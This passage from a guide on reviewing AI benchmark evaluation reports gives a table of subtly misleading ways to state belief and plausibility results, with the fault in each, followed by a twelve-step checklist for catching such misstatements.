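| Misleading version | Fault |
|---|---|
| "Result: 75% ± 25%." | The figure is the midpoint of a belief interval, and most readers will take it for a score. The score is 62%. |
| "It is fully plausible that the model meets the 60% standard." | The sentence gives only the plausibility of 1 and leaves out the belief of 0.5. |
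| "We found no support for a score of 64% or more, which rules it out." | The belief is 0, but the plausibility is 0.5, so the evidence leaves the claim open. |
| "We are 95% confident that the score is between 59% and 69%." | This is the worst-case range from before the review. It is out of date and has no confidence level. |
| "Users can expect the model to complete 62% of similar tasks." | The sentence moves from the benchmark score to the success rate and drops the sampling limits. |
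| "Experts set the weights." | Readers can't tell which experts, from what evidence, or whether they had already seen the score. |
| "Other reasonable weights gave similar results." | There is no table. Changing one distance from 2 to 5 removes all support for the claim. |

Several of these sentences are close to true statements, and none contains an arithmetic mistake, so a reviewer who checks only the calculations would miss nearly all of the faults.

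### A checklist for reviewers

1. Find the claim and the quantity it is about: the benchmark score, the success rate or the attainable score. Check that the conclusion is about the same quantity.
2. Add up the passes, fails and unresolved items. They should equal the number of tasks, and the worst-case range should follow from them.
3. Check that someone also looked for errors among a random sample of the apparently settled items, including passes.
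4. Check that the masses add up to 1, then recalculate the belief and plausibility of the main claim from the focal sets.
5. Ask where each mass comes from. If the answer is judgement, the report should say whose.
6. Ask for dated evidence that the claim, distances and masses were in place before the results. If they changed later, ask for both versions.
7. Look for separate sampling limits, and check how the evaluator handled linked tasks and repeated runs.
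8. Work out the smallest change in a mass or distance that would reverse the conclusion. If it isn't in the sensitivity table, ask why.
9. Check which bound the conclusion relies on. "The model is good enough" needs a high belief, and "the model isn't dangerous" needs a low plausibility of danger.
10. If the report combines several tests, check that it also gives each one separately and explains why they are independent.
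11. Search the text for "confirms", "rules out", "plausible", "confident" and "at least", and compare each use with the numbers.
12. Give the summary to someone outside the project and ask them what the model scored, how sure the evaluator is that it met the threshold, and what remains unknown. If they say that the score is somewhere between 50% and 100%, send the report back.
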